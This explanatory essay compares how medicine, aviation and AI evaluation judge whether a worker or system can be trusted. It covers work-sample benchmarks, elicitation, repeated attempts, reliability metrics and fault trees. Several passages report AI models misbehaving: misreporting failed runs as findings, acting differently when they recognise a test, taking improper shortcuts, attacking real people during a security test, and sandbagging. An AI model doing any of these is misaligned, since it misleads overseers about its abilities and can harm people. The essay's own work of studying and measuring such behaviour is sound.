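Medicine has been moving towards something similar. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a medical educator in the Netherlands, proposed dividing a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", such as handing a patient over to the next shift or getting informed consent for an operation. For each activity, a trainee moves through five levels:

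1. watching only
2. acting with a supervisor in the room
3. acting with a supervisor available nearby
4. acting unsupervised
5. supervising others

A trainee might be at level 4 for handovers and level 2 for inserting a chest drain. Tara Kennedy and colleagues (2008) found that when doctors in teaching hospitals decide whether to let trainees work alone, they consider skill but also look for trainees who know their limits, tell the truth and are conscientious. A trainee can have plenty of medical knowledge and lack all of these propensities.

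A full medical licence still usually covers the whole of medicine, and hospitals restrict which operations a doctor may do. There is little good evidence that task-by-task sign-off makes patients safer, but there is better evidence that skill at a particular task matters. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) had 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each submit a video of one operation, which other surgeons rated without knowing whose it was. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter had complications in 14.5% of cases, against 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. The surgeons were volunteers who picked their own videos, so the test is imperfect, but it seems unlikely that an IQ test would separate 20 qualified surgeons that well.

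Both professions use general tests, mainly to decide whom to train. Air forces give aptitude tests to recruits, and American medical schools use an admissions exam. A mistake at that stage wastes a training place, but a correlation of 0.3 or even 0.5 leaves far too many mistakes for deciding who flies the plane, where one mistake can kill everyone on board. An airline also can't tell from general ability whether a pilot has practised a particular emergency recently, and a pilot with a high average can still have one fatal gap in skill.

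Schmidt and Hunter's explanation, that able people learn the job faster, is weaker for AI agents, because a deployed model mostly starts each session with the abilities it already had, plus whatever notes its harness puts in the prompt. Work samples are more practical for AI than for people, because a company can give a model a hundred trial projects before relying on it.

An examiner can assume a lot about a person. A pilot who can land a jet on one engine can almost certainly also recognise a dog on the runway. Such assumptions are risky with AI models, whose abilities are very uneven, so a work sample for an agent probably needs to be much broader than one for a person.

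### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI, which maintains one of the main general indices, has run this kind of job trial using its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the six models tried, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In an earlier round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against lists of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It also says that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had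 handed it in.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement.

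A score of 65% does not mean that the models are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they may have met the easier requirements. A model can also meet most requirements and still fail most tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 11% of the time. At 90% per requirement this rises to 35%, and at 95% to 60%. Real requirements are not independent, but the arithmetic suggests that models could go from failing most tasks to passing most of them without improving much on each requirement.

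That has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. Earlier in the year, Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand over his work to AI, but it failed every task. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho judged that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine at first but had so many problems that it would be easier to start again. He gave AI a 5% chance of writing a good enough article by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

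Eleven tasks at one small research organisation are a small sample, and the people who set the standard were judging whether models could do their own jobs. A good employee's first draft often comes back with comments too. Still, the organisation publishes a general index, so it had every reason to notice if the top-ranked models could do its work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of jobs. To build it, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, bought samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The index contains 240 projects, most of them real commissions, such as a 3D model of a ring, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. On average,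 a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took under 11.5 hours and half cost under $200.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues considered scoring individual requirements but found that a design could meet them all and still look unprofessional. They report that judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but frequent agreement is expected when nearly every project fails.

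When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testing was complete. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which would be 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%.

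Part of the increase probably comes from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times what the others got, because it costs more to run. But better conditions can't explain the whole increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4%.

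The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI one. It adjusted the AI judge until it passed older models' projects at the same rate as people had, then had it judge two new models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file, and AI agents are still bad at that.

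The projects lean heavily towards pictures, video and sound. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client and work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming. The first exclusion makes the projects easier than real freelancing, where clients change their minds, and the second leaves out some of what AI does best. The 15.8% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do.

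### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has produced much higher scores. It covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or writing a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

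Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. In the first results, on a subset of 220 tasks, they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI has since moved to a second version with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

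In the month when GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval stood at 74%, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals on work that takes hours or days, but GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The finished work is usually a document, slides or a spreadsheet, which suit language models much better than animation does. GDPval's task descriptions also contain everything the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues say that people at work often have to figure out what the task is, and they found that models did worse when the descriptions left out some of the context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that such tasks leave out what happens between them, such as meetings and building trust with clients.

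Experts also disagree about what good work is. Two human graders on GDPval agreed only 71% of the time. A model whose work is at least as good as the professional's in 74% of comparisons may still have done very badly in the other 26%. A slightly clumsy insurance report and one with an invented witness would both count as losses.

APEX-Agents gives models 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with folders full of irrelevant files. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, uses projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks. Stronger models tended to get the obvious parts right but miss details that they could have found only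 by combining several sources.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks with all the context supplied | Expert rates it at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, with irrelevant files | AI marks it against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Fable 5, 2026) |
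| AA-Briefcase | Long projects with thousands of messy files | Meets every requirement | 3% (June 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Research, writing and design | Meets the standard for employees | No model passed (November 2026) |

### A good ranking and a misleading level

Models that score higher on general indices tend to do better on these tests. GPT-5, with 150 points on Epoch's index, completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, Opus 4.6, with 155, completed 4.2%, and Fable 5, with 162.5, completed 15.8%. Fable 5.1 and Astra, which led Epoch's trial in October, were also at or near the top of its index. An employer who knew nothing else about two models released a year apart would therefore be sensible to choose the one with the higher index score.

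The pattern seems to hold across many kinds of work. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged how well AI did on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. They found that performance was high and improving across a wide range of tasks, rather than jumping in one kind of work at a time. If AI improves at most things together, a general index will be a decent guide to how its performance at work will change.

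But an index can rank models perfectly without showing whether the best one is good enough. A correlation doesn't change if every model's work gets worse by the same amount. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge ranked models much as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its pass rates for the newest two were more than double the human ones. Likewise, GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but nobody could have predicted from that score that it would fail more than 98% of the freelance projects.

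The ranking is also less useful when the candidates are close together, just as aptitude scores were for the 136 best-qualified pilots. By late October, four leading models were within a few points of one another on Epoch's index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. Astra led overall with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for programming by the overall score would have picked the weaker one. Some exceptions to the ranking are larger. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 1.25% of the freelance projects, behind much older systems, and Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

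An employer's choice of work test matters because tests cover different fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They think testers should concentrate on fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leave out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it would be little use to an estate agent or to someone worried about an AI agent with access to a benefits system.

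### Test scores and what happens inside AI companies

Work tests don't directly measure performance on the job, but AI companies have started to publish data on how their own staff use agents. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares this data with forecasts based on general indices and time horizons. At OpenAI, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

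Some of this gap arises because METR's human times come from people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that this makes up to a tenfold difference, which would leave a gap of a factor of three or four. The 80% standard also understates how useful the agents are. Their 46% success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks could save a lot of time if someone checked the results, but would be alarming if nobody did.

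Naam's more important claim is that the gap between the index and real work is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If real work were always 33 times harder than the index suggested, forecasters could simply divide by 33, which would set their forecasts back by about five doublings. One possible reason for the slow growth is that staff give better agents harder work. A researcher who trusts an agent with routine 20-minute jobs may start handing over the awkward ones, and the success rate at 20 minutes would then rise slowly even if the agent had improved a lot. Companies could check this by giving each new model the same set of old internal tasks.

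## Best performance and dependable performance

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a certain kind of network on one attempt in twenty. That success rate is much too low for a company to rely on the agent. But it is high enough to be dangerous, because a criminal who ran the agent 60 times would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), if the attempts were independent.

An assessor checking whether a system could do harm needs to know the best it can do with good tools, plenty of computing power and repeated attempts. An employer deciding whether to trust it with a job needs to know how often it fails in ordinary use. Testers use pass@4, the chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, for the first purpose and pass^4, the chance of succeeding in all four, for the second. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@4 of 94% and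 a pass^4 of 6%. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons fall between these two kinds of measure.

### One model, two harnesses

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's best performance. Testers choose the prompt, harness, computing budget and number of attempts, and they can also train the model further on the ability in question. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds running several agents together and connecting the model to whatever tools help it most. The policy also calls for testers to match their efforts to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. This makes sense because a government's hackers would get more out of a model than an amateur would. The review argues that the developer should explain what resources it assumes those people have.

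The harness alone can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries them forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the record when it gets long.

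Those two scores come from different effort settings, "max" and "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who tried only the standard harness on the low setting would have concluded that Astra was bad at these games. At the max setting, the Provider Adapter produced better results and also cost less, with the run costing about $17,000 compared to $26,000 with the standard harness.

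The ARC Prize Foundation now publishes both scores. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter gives better evidence of what Astra can do. It uses general features that OpenAI designed for the model, unlike the game-specific harnesses that the foundation excludes from its rankings. OpenAI's launch page for Astra advertises the 99.9%, which would mislead anyone who compared it with another model's score on the standard harness.

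### Budgets and repeated attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has studied how computing power affects test results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

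On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million raised scores by an average of 12 points. A tenfold increase raised FrontierMath scores by about as much, though the researchers used only 12 of its problems. On a software engineering test that already had a generous budget, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. Raising the budget on a medical test also added only 0.3 points, even though its usual budget was tiny.

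Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks where the team examined it. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Whether testers should give this feedback depends on the danger they are testing for. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt worked, but someone following bad medical advice may not discover the mistake for years.

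To check whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues looked at whether scores were still rising when it ran out. They calculated

g = (y(L) − y(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where L is the budget limit and y is the score, in percentage points, at a given budget. The result is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if scores kept rising at the same rate. For example, if a model scores 40% with half the budget and 43% with all of it, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. The team treated anything under 1 point as a plateau. On 71 hacking puzzles, none of the ten models had reached a plateau by 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show the best they could do.

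Testers sometimes have good reasons to use a small token budget. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens when measuring their time horizons on hacking tasks, so that it could compare results over time. AISI acknowledged that the limit held the models back. Without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limited results are useful for tracking the trend, but the results without the limit better show what an attacker could achieve.

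### What a failed test proves

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because it ran out of tokens, lacked a tool, misunderstood the instructions or refused the task. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it describes how testers elicited the performance. A plateau in performance is better evidence of inability than a single failure, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or poor harness can also cause a plateau.

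Success is much easier to interpret than failure, because a model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

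AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve them. But the test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The two Astra models may therefore be able to do more than they did in the test and still fail against a company with a good security team. Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because a better harness might have been enough for it to succeed.

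### When models recognise a test

Tests of propensity can also mislead because a model may realise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Newer models may therefore recognise tests that seemed realistic to older ones.

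But a model that notices a test won't necessarily behave differently. A model that suspected it was being tested even in real use might behave the same way there as in tests. Assessors need to know how much a model's behaviour changes between the two.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working, and that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. It also reports that, depending on the model, the agents' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

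All six models did worse when they thought they were being tested, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, apparently because they often guessed wrong about what the test was for. Agents that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings respected them 61% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their scores a lot and telling them the wrong one lowered them a lot.

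The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for comparing models, even though it gave an inaccurate estimate of how often they ignored warnings in real use.

Other models may behave better when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

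A developer should therefore report not only how often a model is aware of being tested, but also how much that awareness changes its behaviour and in which direction. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, this awareness appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of what those choices would otherwise have been.

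Dismissing bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real would also be a mistake. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure whether or not the model thinks it is in a simulation.

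The corresponding worry for capability tests is sandbagging, which *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes as a model strategically underperforming in an evaluation. A model may recognise a test without sandbagging, but one that can't tell when it is being tested would find it harder to underperform only in tests. Sandbagging can only hide abilities, so it is a reason to trust failed tests less, but not to doubt that the Astra models can do what they did to Zero Energy.

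### Succeeding every time

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, it would need to succeed on about 99% of runs.

Failures are often not independent, which can make an agent easier or harder to use. Two agents might have the same accuracy score because each processes 90% of a company's invoices correctly. If the first makes mistakes at random and the second gets only foreign-currency invoices wrong, but always gets those wrong, a clerk can take over the foreign-currency invoices from the second agent but would have to check everything the first one does.

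Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure what accuracy leaves out. The team, from Princeton University, includes Arvind Narayanan as well as Kapoor. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics between them:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
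- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a data format changes or a tool stops working.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks the rules it was given, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

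Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, then faced reworded instructions, altered formats and deliberately broken tools.

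Reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, it rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone planning to connect an agent to a payment system.

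Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check.

### Whether consistency is the right thing to measure

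Part of this finding may come from how the team measured consistency. For each task, one of their metrics is

C = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. So if a new model succeeds three times out of five on a hard task that its predecessor always failed, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although most people would prefer the new model. Some of the apparent lack of progress could simply come from models starting to solve harder tasks. This would not explain why rewording an instruction still causes trouble.

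McFadyen and colleagues got a more encouraging result by looking only at tasks that a model had solved in at least two of its five runs. On five of the six benchmarks they analysed, newer models solved such tasks more consistently than older ones. But they allowed up to 999 submissions per run and gave credit if any one was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An employer usually cannot tell which of an agent's answers is right, so the stricter scoring is closer to ordinary use.

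The two studies are compatible. Newer models can do more than older ones, and do it more dependably, but their dependability has improved less than their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with a single harness for each, so the reliability of other agents could be quite different. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without review. A 90% success rate may be fine for a coding assistant whose user checks its work but unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds by itself.

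### Easy questions

Models can be unreliable even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, grouped in families of four close variants. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

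The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they mostly had the ability but did not use it dependably. The gap between the best and the consistent result ranged from 8 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models to 80 for the least reliable.

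The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and they also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. So the models would probably have done better on a random sample of easy questions. The test leaves out tools and multi-step work, so it measures the model rather than a whole agent.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This matters for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, because an agent that misreads a button may click the wrong one even if it reasons well about what to do next.

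### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a company tries out an agent on n invoices and it gets all of them right. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for f. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

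f ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper confidence bound. If the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, n trials without a failure would occur no more than about 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower than 3/n.

If the agent gets 100 out of 100 invoices right, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. For a company with 2,000 invoices a month, that would mean 60 mistakes a month. To be confident that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 200, the company would need 600 invoices without an error. If one error turned up, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of invoices checked, and the company would need nearly 950 invoices to support the same claim.

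The trial invoices also have to resemble the ones the agent will handle later. Processing the same invoice correctly 600 times shows very little about how the agent will handle a different one. The bound doesn't apply to attacks, because someone who hides instructions in an invoice is choosing the case most likely to fail.

Testing for rare failures quickly becomes impractical. Showing that an agent causes a disaster less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without one. Self-driving cars face the same problem with test mileage. If the company switched to a new model or harness halfway through testing the agent, it could not safely count the earlier runs.

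## Aircraft and nuclear plants: estimating failures before they happen

Aviation regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by test flying, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Nuclear regulators likewise can't wait for enough meltdowns to estimate their rate. Both industries therefore estimate the rate of disasters from the rates of the smaller failures that lead to them.

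### Ranking failures by severity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how makers of large airliners can show that their systems are safe enough. Engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions, such as braking or warning of a stall. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working, or worked when it shouldn't. They put each of these "failure conditions" in one of five classes, and the class determines how often the condition may occur.

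| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be too overloaded to fly properly, or a few people may die | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

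The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible catastrophe was impractical, so the regulators assumed there were 100 and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It also warns that a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

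Engineers must also assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

The same screen needs far more scrutiny if it shows pilots their airspeed than if it shows passengers a film. Deciding this doesn't require rating how sophisticated the aircraft's computers are.

### A fault tree with two sensors

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Suppose a system pushes an aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall, and doing so at the wrong moment would be catastrophic. It acts only when two sensors both report that the nose is too high. Each sensor gives a false reading of this sort once in 100,000 flight hours. Both have to be wrong, so engineers join them with an AND gate and multiply. For a one-hour flight, the probability is

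10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the limit. If either sensor could trigger the system alone, engineers would use an OR gate and add the probabilities. The result would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 20,000 times the limit.

Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that a share β of each sensor's failures comes from something that affects both, such as ice or a mechanic's mistake. If p is the failure rate of one sensor, the probability that both fail is roughly

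((1 − β)p)² + βp.

With p = 10⁻⁵ and β = 1%, the first term is still about 10⁻¹⁰, but the second is 10⁻⁷. The system is therefore about a thousand times more likely to fail than first calculated, and 100 times over the limit. A third sensor would hardly help if the same ice could block all three. The system would meet the limit only if fewer than about one in 10,000 sensor failures had a shared cause, and few manufacturers would have enough data to show that.

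Engineers call these common-cause failures. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle after take-off from Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the working sensor because it disagreed with the other two, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the whole set as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic. Manufacturers also have to allow for backups that break without anyone noticing. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed by the time of a check is about one in 1,000. The main system must then fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the chance of both failing to one in a billion per hour.

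### Software assurance levels

Software doesn't wear out like a sensor, and every copy contains the same mistakes. Complex software also has too many possible states to test them all. Aviation standards therefore govern how developers write and check software. SAE's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the main standard, which has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The FAA accepts the standard and expects developers to meet every objective for their software's level.

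At level A, for example, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision. This is good evidence that the software meets its requirements, but it does not prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and it offers little protection if the requirements are wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

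Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the tail moving by itself as a familiar emergency and correct it within seconds. Because of this rating, the rule against single failures didn't apply, and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but kept the "major" rating.

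On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

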